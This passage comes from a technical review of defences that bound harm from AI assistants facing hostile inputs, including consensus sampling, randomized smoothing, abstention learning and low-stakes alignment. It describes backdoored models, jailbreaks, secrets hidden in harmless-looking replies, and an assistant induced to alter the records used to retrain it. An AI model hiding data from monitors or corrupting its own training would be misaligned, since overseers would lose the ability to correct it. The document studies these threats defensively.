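The experiments covered Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the drafts and the guide had 184 million parameters. Emde and colleagues set k so that the check wrongly rejected 10 per cent of permitted texts. The bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95 per cent of the texts on other subjects. In the medical test, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability Llama itself gave the text after an ordinary prompt.

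But a certificate for a whole sample depends on its worst text, so it is much weaker. In the medical test, the check had to reject 15 per cent of permitted answers to bring the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every off-subject text. The researchers also used a medical benchmark, where they counted a question only if Llama chose the right answer and the correct written answer passed the check.

| Largest bound for any off-subject text | Benchmark score |
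|---|---|
| No check | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

In their example, a firm that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate an unwanted reply once a year needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹. A bound of 10⁻⁵ would allow a particular unwanted reply about once every three hours if every request were an attack. The off-subject texts came from existing collections, such as film reviews and general-knowledge questions, and were not written to get past the guide. The figures therefore show how VALID treats ordinary off-subject text, not how large the bound is for the worst possible reply.

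The bound is possible because the guide doesn't receive the prompt, but this also limits what the check can enforce. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax adviser who is asked how often to shower and answers "Once a year." That sentence appears in the permitted text used to train the guide, so the check lets it through. The problem is worse for the mail-order firm. The clerk often writes a customer's own address in his replies, so a guide trained on them treats addresses as normal. Without the prompt, it can't check whether the address in a draft belongs to the person who wrote the letter. VALID could stop the assistant from writing essays or computer code, but it would do little to stop it from giving out another customer's address, the one thing the clerk would never do.

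### Replies that several models find likely

A second descendant of the copyright method lets every model read the prompt. In Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, the developers have several models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the system picks a model at random, has it draft a reply, and works out the probability that every model gives to that draft. It then accepts the draft with probability

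(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities).

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose the firm has three models and s is 2. An attacker has tampered with one so that it always answers a certain letter with another customer's address. The other two each give that reply a probability of one in a million. If the firm chose a model at random to answer the letter, it would disclose the address about a third of the time. Under consensus sampling, the two lowest probabilities average one in a million and all three average about a third. The system accepts the draft with a probability equal to the ratio of these averages, about three in a million. It therefore discloses the address with a probability of one in a million per round, the same as if the firm used only the other two models.

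This works for any reply. The chance that the system drafts a reply in a given round is the average of all the models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest. That average can't exceed the average over any particular s models, including the s safest. Adding up over a set of unwanted replies, and over R rounds, gives

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models,

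where risk is the probability of any reply in the set. The formula covers the whole set at once, so rewording doesn't get around it as it does with VALID, and nobody has to list or even define the unwanted replies.

The drawback is that the system sometimes abstains. For each possible reply, take the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, and let Z be the sum of these averages over all replies. Each round produces an accepted draft with probability Z, so all R rounds fail, and the system abstains, with probability (1 − Z)^R. With R = 10, an average risk of 10⁻⁶ and an overlap Z of 0.3, the risk is at most 10⁻⁵ and the system abstains on 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, of such letters. Doubling R doubles the bound on the risk but cuts abstention to less than 0.1 per cent. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can reduce either the risk or the abstention rate without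 increasing the other, if risk is measured by the worst case over which models are safe.

Their paper also uses "overlap" in a second sense, which gives a weaker result. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all replies, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.3 in this sense, the third can still reduce Z to 0.15 by assigning zero probability to the replies the safe models share. The system may then abstain on about 20 per cent of letters.

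### Long replies and shared mistakes

Safe models may overlap very little when replies are long. Suppose one model uses British spelling nine times in ten, another uses American spelling nine times in ten, and they agree on everything else. If each model samples a convention at the start and uses it throughout, they overlap by 0.2 whatever the reply's length. If each samples a convention separately for each of 20 affected words, their overlap is below one in 27,000, and the system almost always abstains. Raising R enough to prevent this would make the bound on the risk useless. Kalai and colleagues think that good language models tend to keep to a convention once they start using it, but they accept that current models may have very little overlap. They expect the method to work better for short, constrained answers. The mail-order firm could use it to decide whether to grant a refund, refuse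 it or ask for a receipt, and use a template for the wording.

An input that misleads all the models at once is a more serious problem. The formula holds for every prompt, but the bound it gives depends on the models' risk on that prompt. If some letter makes each of three models disclose an address nine times in ten, then with R = 10 the bound is 9, which places no limit on a probability. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to do more against backdoors than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models separately, but some jailbreaks work on many models.

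Steering by evidence is likely to cause this kind of shared failure, because all models that have learned the trade-wide file well should respond to the same evidence. The models would agree, and the system would accept their drafts. Consensus sampling helps most with errors peculiar to one model. For instance, it would mostly abstain on pictures like those that made the robust image classifiers described earlier disagree.

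The bound also applies to one letter at a time. A risk of 10⁻⁵ per letter allows an average of one disclosure per 100,000 hostile letters, and frozen models don't learn from earlier ones. Secrets can leak faster if one model hides them in text that looks harmless. Kalai and colleagues prove that a reply can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret that the safe models don't reveal, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10. Over ten replies the limit is 35 bits, enough to identify one address among billions. Aloni Cohen found the same weakness in the original copyright guarantee, where a fixed series of prompts can extract b bits of the training data each time.

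Kalai and colleagues tested this kind of leak with real models, in what they call a sanity check. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures with the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third hid an invented credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did so, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent with one round to zero with four. However, zero leaks in 30 prompts is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 12 per cent. The test was also easy, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, while the third stood out by giving its own picture a probability of one.

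### A version that always answers

A variant from December 2025, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), the system runs R rounds as before. If it has rejected every draft, it goes back to the s drafts that came closest to acceptance (or to all of them, if there are fewer than s). Among these it returns the one with the highest total probability under the models that like it most, counting as many models as the developers assume to be unsafe. The bound on the risk becomes

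R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that this last step picks an unwanted reply.

In the example with R = 10 and Z = 0.3, the new term is 0.028 × ρ. If ρ is close to one, the total is nearly 3 per cent instead of 10⁻⁵. The paper argues that the new term becomes negligible as R grows, but this holds only if Z isn't tiny, and Z may be tiny for long replies.

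The last step can make an unsafe reply very likely, as the example of the firm's three models shows. Suppose the two safe models write long replies that hardly overlap, so their drafts have almost no chance of acceptance. The third model's disclosure has a three-in-a-million chance of acceptance, which is now the highest of any draft. It also has the highest probability under any single model, because the third model gives it probability one. The last step therefore returns the disclosure whenever it is among the ten drafts, which happens 98 per cent of the time. Plain consensus sampling would almost always abstain.

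In the paper's experiments, the variant had an average "safe rate" of 77.42 per cent, compared with 12.56 per cent for plain consensus sampling. This measure counts a result as safe only if a safe model produced the reply, so abstentions lower the rate, and plain consensus sampling abstained 75.75 per cent of the time. About 52 per cent of the replies it did give came from safe models, which is still a lower share than the variant's. The measure also ignores what the replies contained, and the researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones. The results are therefore evidence that the variant answers more often, but only weak evidence that its answers do less harm.

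### Certificates around a single letter

Randomized smoothing is an older kind of certificate that limits the effect of small changes to an input. The system makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. An attacker's small change to the input changes the copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority.

For example, the firm might decide whether to grant or refuse the claim in a 100-word letter by taking a vote over random selections of ten words. If an attacker replaces three words, 27 per cent of the selections include at least one of them. The other 73 per cent are unchanged, so the vote can shift by at most 27 percentage points. If 80 per cent of selections favoured a refusal before the attack, at least 53 per cent still do. This holds whichever words the attacker replaces and whatever the replacements are.

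Even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee once a fraudster replaces seven words, because more than half of the selections then include at least one replaced word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the certificate for one letter covers about 10³⁷ variants, but there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible letters of that length. The certificate also covers only variants of a letter that the system already classifies correctly, and a fraudster's letter needn't be close to one.

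SmoothLLM applies the same idea to jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the attack is a string added to a request, and that it fails once a certain number of characters in that string change. If the attack then fails on each altered copy with probability 0.8, it fails on at least five of ten copies 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if the probability is 0.4.

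*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens the assumption to require only that altering enough characters defeats the attack with high probability. It estimates how quickly attacks stop working by fitting a curve to measured success rates. The weaker assumption is more realistic for the measured attacks, but the guarantee depends on new attacks being as fragile as the old ones. A persuasive letter in plain English doesn't satisfy either version of the assumption, because it would still work with several spelling mistakes.

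## Which guarantees hold if the inputs are restricted or the system may abstain?

No known useful guarantee covers every input and still lets the system reply freely. Some results in learning theory restrict how an adversary may choose the inputs, and others allow the system to abstain. Most of them concern imitating someone who follows a fixed rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a refund.

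### An opponent who cannot aim precisely

Suppose the clerk grants every claim below a certain amount, and amounts can have any number of decimal places. An opponent can always send a claim in the middle of the range where the cut-off may still lie. The assistant then has no evidence about which side of the cut-off the claim falls on, so it errs about half the time, indefinitely. This class of rules has a VC dimension of 1, so it is easy to learn from ordinary letters, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite.

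*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) limits the adversary to choosing a probability distribution for each input, which is then drawn at random. The adversary may base this choice on everything that has happened so far, but the distribution may not make any set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed base distribution. If σ is 1, the inputs are drawn from the base distribution itself, and as σ approaches zero, the adversary becomes free to choose any input.

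Suppose σ is 1/5 and ordinary claims are spread evenly over the possible amounts. Once the clerk's answers have narrowed the doubtful range to a millionth of its original width, the opponent can hit it with a probability of at most five in a million. For a class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that some learner makes few more mistakes over T letters than the best rule in the class. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the expected excess is at most

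√(T × d × ln(T/(dσ))) + d × ln(T/(dσ)).

With d = 10 and a million letters, this is about 12,000 mistakes if no letter can become more than five times as common, and about 16,000 if the limit is a million times. The bound hardly grows with the limit because the learner sees the right answer after every letter, whereas for a network with frozen weights, the bound on the average error grows in proportion to the limit.

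The proof compares the opponent's T letters with a pool of somewhat more than T/σ independent draws from the base distribution. Haghtalab and colleagues show how to generate the letters and the pool together so that the pool almost certainly contains every letter. If a pool of that size rarely contains a draw from some small problem area, the opponent rarely picks a letter from that area either, however cleverly he adapts.

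Their learner has to know the base distribution. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, drop this requirement. Their setting is also closer to imitation, because the learner predicts with probabilities. Its regret is the expected KL divergence between the clerk's distribution and its own, summed over all letters. They assume realizability. Against an adaptive opponent, the learner is a Bayes mixture over a finite set of models that approximates the whole class on the letters seen so far, and it periodically restarts with a new set. The regret is at most about √(dT/σ) nats, where d measures how fast the set has to grow as the approximation gets finer.

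Concentration now raises the bound much more. With d = 10 and a million letters, the bound is about 7,000 nats if σ is 1/5 and over three million nats if σ is one in a million. The second figure is more than a forecaster would lose by giving every yes-or-no answer a probability of one half. Liu and Roy prove that not knowing the base distribution makes some extra loss unavoidable in general. Faster rates are possible when the learner does know it, which is the case that *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment* (2023) covers.

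For a finite class, the result does not improve on the guarantee of an ordinary mixture. With 2²⁰ models and σ = 1/5, Liu and Roy's bound is about 8,300 nats, while an equally weighted mixture has an allowance of 13.86 nats whatever the letters are. Restricting the letters helps with classes too large to list, such as the class that includes every possible cut-off.

Text also needs a sensible base distribution. Haghtalab and colleagues use the uniform distribution, but nearly all strings of 100 words are gibberish, so even honest customers' letters would look extremely concentrated by comparison. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) notes that its results for smoothed opponents hold for any known base distribution. The firm could therefore use its ordinary mail as the base, and 1/σ would limit how many times more common a letter could become than it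 is there.

Nobody can make a fraudster write at random, but the firm could limit how much more common any claim becomes by replacing free text with a form. If the form allows 1,000 different claims, and honest customers submit each of them at least once in 10,000 claims, no claim can become more than 10,000 times as common. Limiting who may write helps less. If registration keeps attackers to 1 per cent of the mail, but they all send a letter that honest customers send once in a trillion letters, that letter is still ten billion times as common as usual.

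The learner doesn't always need to know which restriction applies. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) proves that for several natural classes, including linear classifiers, a single learner can learn under any restriction that makes learning possible, though one of those restrictions must hold.

### Holding the letters and answering them together

The assistant could instead face arbitrary letters but see all of them before answering any. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that has labelled examples from one distribution, P, and a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. An opponent who knows the learner's code and its trained classifier may have written the whole batch. The learner then decides which inputs to answer and which to reject.

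The system needs the option to reject because it would otherwise have to guess about letters unlike any in the file. It also needs the batch, because an opponent who found a single error could otherwise repeat it in every letter, and nothing in the file would reveal the attack.

The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for other rules that fit the file equally well. Suppose the clerk granted all the old claims below £50 and refused all those above £80, and the assistant uses a cut-off of £70. A cut-off of £52 also fits the file, but gives different answers for claims between £52 and £70. If more than a share ε of the new letters fall in that range, Rejectron rejects the whole range and looks for another such rule. It stops when no rule that fits the file disagrees with the assistant on more than a share ε of the remaining letters.

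The clerk's rule is one of the possible rivals. If the assistant were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the letters not yet rejected, the clerk's rule would disagree with it on those letters, and Rejectron would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a letter from the file, so it is unlikely to reject many new letters from the same source.

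With n letters in the file and n in the batch, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers and the share of honest letters rejected are both at most

√(2d × log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n.

For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, this is 2 per cent with a million letters and 17 per cent with 10,000. In ordinary learning the error shrinks roughly as d/n, but here it shrinks as √(d/n), and for some classes provably no method does better. The result also assumes that some rule in the class matches the clerk exactly. If the best rule errs on a share η of letters, errors and false rejections together can't in general fall below the order of √η, or about 10 per cent when η is 1 per cent.

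The guarantee does not limit how many hostile letters the algorithm rejects, nor should it. But it does limit rejections of letters that are only moderately more common than in P. If a kind of letter is at most Λ times as common as in P, rejected letters of that kind make up a share of all letters that is at most Λ times the share of P that the algorithm rejects.

The firm can easily meet the main condition by holding each day's letters until the evening. But the size of the batch matters as much as the size of the file. For some classes, the lower bound on errors and false rejections is on the order of √(d/m) for a batch of m letters, or about 10 per cent for d = 10 and 1,000 letters a day.

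Repeating an adversarial input now works against the attacker, because many similar inputs are easier to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten letters, with an attacker who found images that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. In a second test, they mixed capitals into the batch, although the classifier had learned only lower-case letters. A variant of Rejectron that uses no labels kept its accuracy high, and most of the images it rejected were adversarial or capitals. But an attacker who sends an adversarial input only once can still succeed, because one wrong answer in a million is far below the 2 per cent that the theorem allows.

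### Hostile letters among honest ones

Customers may not want to wait until the evening, so the assistant may have to handle each letter as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) covers this case. Before each letter, an adversary decides whether to insert one of his own or let through an honest one, drawn from a fixed distribution. The assistant answers or abstains without knowing which kind it has received, and then learns the clerk's answer. A wrong answer always counts against it, but an abstention counts against it only if the letter was honest.

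For the clerk with a cut-off, the assistant never gives a wrong answer if it abstains whenever a claim falls between the largest amount he has granted and the smallest he has refused. After n honest claims, the next honest one is equally likely to have any rank by size, so it rarely lands in that gap. Over a million letters, the assistant abstains on at most about 28 honest claims in expectation, however many letters the adversary inserts.

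For richer classes, abstaining whenever any two surviving models disagree is too cautious. If the clerk might also grant claims in a second, rarely used range, the surviving models disagree about nearly every claim he has not yet answered. Goel and colleagues therefore let the assistant risk a wrong answer when being wrong would teach it a lot. They measure the remaining uncertainty by drawing a few honest letters at random and taking the probability that every combination of yes and no answers to them still fits some surviving model. For each new letter, the assistant works out how much uncertainty would remain after a yes and after a no. If most of it would remain either way, the assistant abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so that if it is wrong, learning the right answer removes a large part of the uncertainty.

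If the assistant knows the distribution of honest letters, this rule makes at most d² × ln T mistakes on average and abstains on at most 6d honest letters. That is about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions for d = 10 and a million letters. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines the measures for different numbers of letters into one and lowers these figures to 480 mistakes and two expected abstentions. Its limit on mistakes holds on every sequence, even against an adaptive adversary.

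Not knowing the distribution is expensive here too. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for every class of finite VC dimension, against an adversary who fixes his letters in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off, which is of the order of T^α mistakes and d × T^(1−α) abstentions on honest letters. The developers may choose any α from 0 up to 1. For d = 10 and a million letters, ignoring constants:

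| α | Mistakes | Abstentions on honest letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 630,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 63,000 | 160 |

A fraudster who reads each reply before writing his next letter is an adaptive adversary. When the adversary is adaptive and the distribution is unknown, researchers have guarantees only for classes with extra structure. For linear classifiers on inputs of p numbers, Blanchard and colleagues' bound on mistakes has an additional term of the order of p⁵ × log⁵ T, where T is the number of letters. With p = 10 and a million letters, that term is far larger than the number of letters. Yu and Blanchard's paper left open whether every class of finite VC dimension allows a useful guarantee against such adversaries.

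The theorems allow any number of hostile letters, so the firm has no need to limit who writes to it, except to spare the clerk the letters on which the assistant abstains. The clerk's feedback is the harder condition. Both Goel and colleagues and Blanchard and colleagues can do without his answers to the letters on which the assistant abstained, but not without his answers to the rest. A firm would naturally arrange things the other way round, with the clerk taking over when the assistant abstains and nobody checking the replies it sends. The assistant would then learn nothing from a wrong answer, and an attacker could use the same letter again. (The methods that query a mentor, described earlier, avoid this problem by assuming that similar letters need similar answers.)

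The choice of d = 10 also makes all these bounds look stronger than they would be for large neural networks. A class of such networks has a far higher VC dimension, perhaps higher than the number of letters the firm will ever receive, in which case the bounds guarantee nothing.

### Testing whether the mail has changed

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) have the learner make one decision about the whole source of new letters instead of a separate decision about each letter. The learner sees labelled old letters and unlabelled new ones, and either rejects the new source or accepts it and outputs a classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about the new source. With high probability, any classifier the learner outputs has error at most ε on the new source, and the learner accepts if the new letters come from the same distribution as the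 old ones.

One version of the test computes the average, over the new letters, of every product of up to k of the numbers that describe a letter, and rejects if any average differs noticeably from its value in training. Otherwise, the method fits a polynomial of degree k to the old letters and uses it to classify the new ones. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages of such products. If these match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the old letters also nearly agree on the new ones. The method works for any rule that suitable polynomials bound tightly from above and below.

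With 100 numbers per letter and products of up to four of them, the test compares about 4.6 million averages, which is feasible. Klivans and colleagues obtain efficient tests for several classes, including linear classifiers and decision trees, if the training data follow a bell curve or consist of random bits. For some other classes, any such test takes time exponential in the number of inputs, d, although ordinary learning takes time exponential only in about √d. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks, with a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer under conditions on the training data.

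Efficient algorithms cannot avoid such conditions. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without assumptions on the training distribution, deciding whether to reject a whole source of inputs is as hard as deciding which individual inputs to reject, as Goldwasser and colleagues do. Under standard hardness assumptions, both tasks are then computationally intractable even for linear classifiers.

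The test is attractive to the firm because it needs no new answers from the clerk. It would suit a gradual change in the customers, such as expansion into a new country. It offers little protection from a lone fraudster, because one letter in a million barely moves an average and the theorem permits an error of ε. The firm would also have to repeat the test, since an attacker can wait until after it. Nobody has shown that the clerk's letters, in any numerical form, meet the conditions on the training data.

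### From yes-or-no decisions to written replies

Extensions to generative models mostly go back to assuming a weaker opponent. According to the review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), statistical guarantees for abstention hold over a distribution of prompts, which a set of calibration prompts has to represent. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a bound for language models on a new distribution of prompts, provided that prompts can be sampled from it and an automatic checker can grade the answers. With 1,000 graded prompts and a 1 per cent chance that the bound fails, the main term in the margin of error is about five percentage points. The bound does not cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, because they cannot be sampled.

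*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) allows an adaptive adversary, who picks each question and its right answer after seeing the earlier rounds. The system answers or abstains, then learns only whether it gave a correct answer. Correctness depends on a separate criterion, such as whether one text implies another, and not on exact wording. The method is designed to keep the share of given answers that are wrong near a level the developers choose. At a level of 1 per cent, 100,000 answers may include 1,000 wrong ones, and the adversary has some influence over which ones are wrong.

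In *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026), the generator produces one text per round and then sees one example picked by an adversary. Its regret relative to a candidate language is the number of invalid texts it has produced minus the number of invalid examples. This definition allows for imperfect demonstrators, but the generator receives no letter to answer.

Developers can also train a language model to abstain, but no theorem guarantees that it will do so when it should. In the experiments in *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), models that learned to abstain on questions about time transferred the skill only partly to other subjects, and reinforcement learning made them overconfident on those subjects. An attacker's letter is likely to be further from the training data than a new subject. Consensus sampling, by contrast, abstains under a rule that Kalai and colleagues can analyse for any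 prompt, but it needs several models, enough of which are safe.

### When no single mistake matters much

Every guarantee in this section permits some errors, so it matters how much harm an error does. Paul Christiano's 2021 post *low stakes alignment* describes a setting where only average performance matters. He calls stakes low if no small group of decisions can do much harm by itself, because developers can collect new data and retrain the system before the damage adds up. If the letters change, the assistant does badly until developers retrain it on the new ones.

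Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the eventual outcome, assuming good decisions ever after. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before training on a decision can affect later ones. Christiano's goal is for the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to be at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose the assistant's worst possible mistake on a letter is a needless £20 refund. If the firm retrains it after every ten letters, the bound for a million letters is £200,000, ignoring constants, or 1 per cent of the £20 million at stake. If the firm retrains it every 1,000 letters, the bound is the full £20 million, and its share of the sum at stake falls to 10 per cent only after a hundred million letters.

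This guarantee is a goal for neural networks, but it has not been proved. The standard proof for gradient descent requires a convex loss, which roughly means that every local minimum is also a global minimum, and neural networks don't have one. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold in practice relative to the best model that training can find. His argument is plausible but heuristic.

Disclosing someone's address is different from giving a refund, because retraining may prevent the next disclosure but cannot take back the first. No later decision can repair the damage, so the definition counts all of it in ρ. If the firm values that harm at £100,000, the bound for a million letters is a billion pounds, even with retraining after every ten. An attacker can also send the same letter several times before the retrained version arrives. Some errors would disable retraining itself, for example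 if a letter induced the assistant to alter the record of the clerk's answers, so Christiano requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly.

Low stakes don't guarantee a good outcome either. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand. The clerk could correct needless refunds only if he recognised them as needless.

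Still, the firm can meet this condition more easily than most of the others, because it concerns the consequences of a reply rather than the letters. The firm can cap the refunds the assistant may grant by itself, and hold each reply for a day so that the clerk can withdraw it. It can also check who is writing and give the assistant access only to that customer's records. An assistant that has never seen another customer's address, in training or in use, can disclose one only by guessing.
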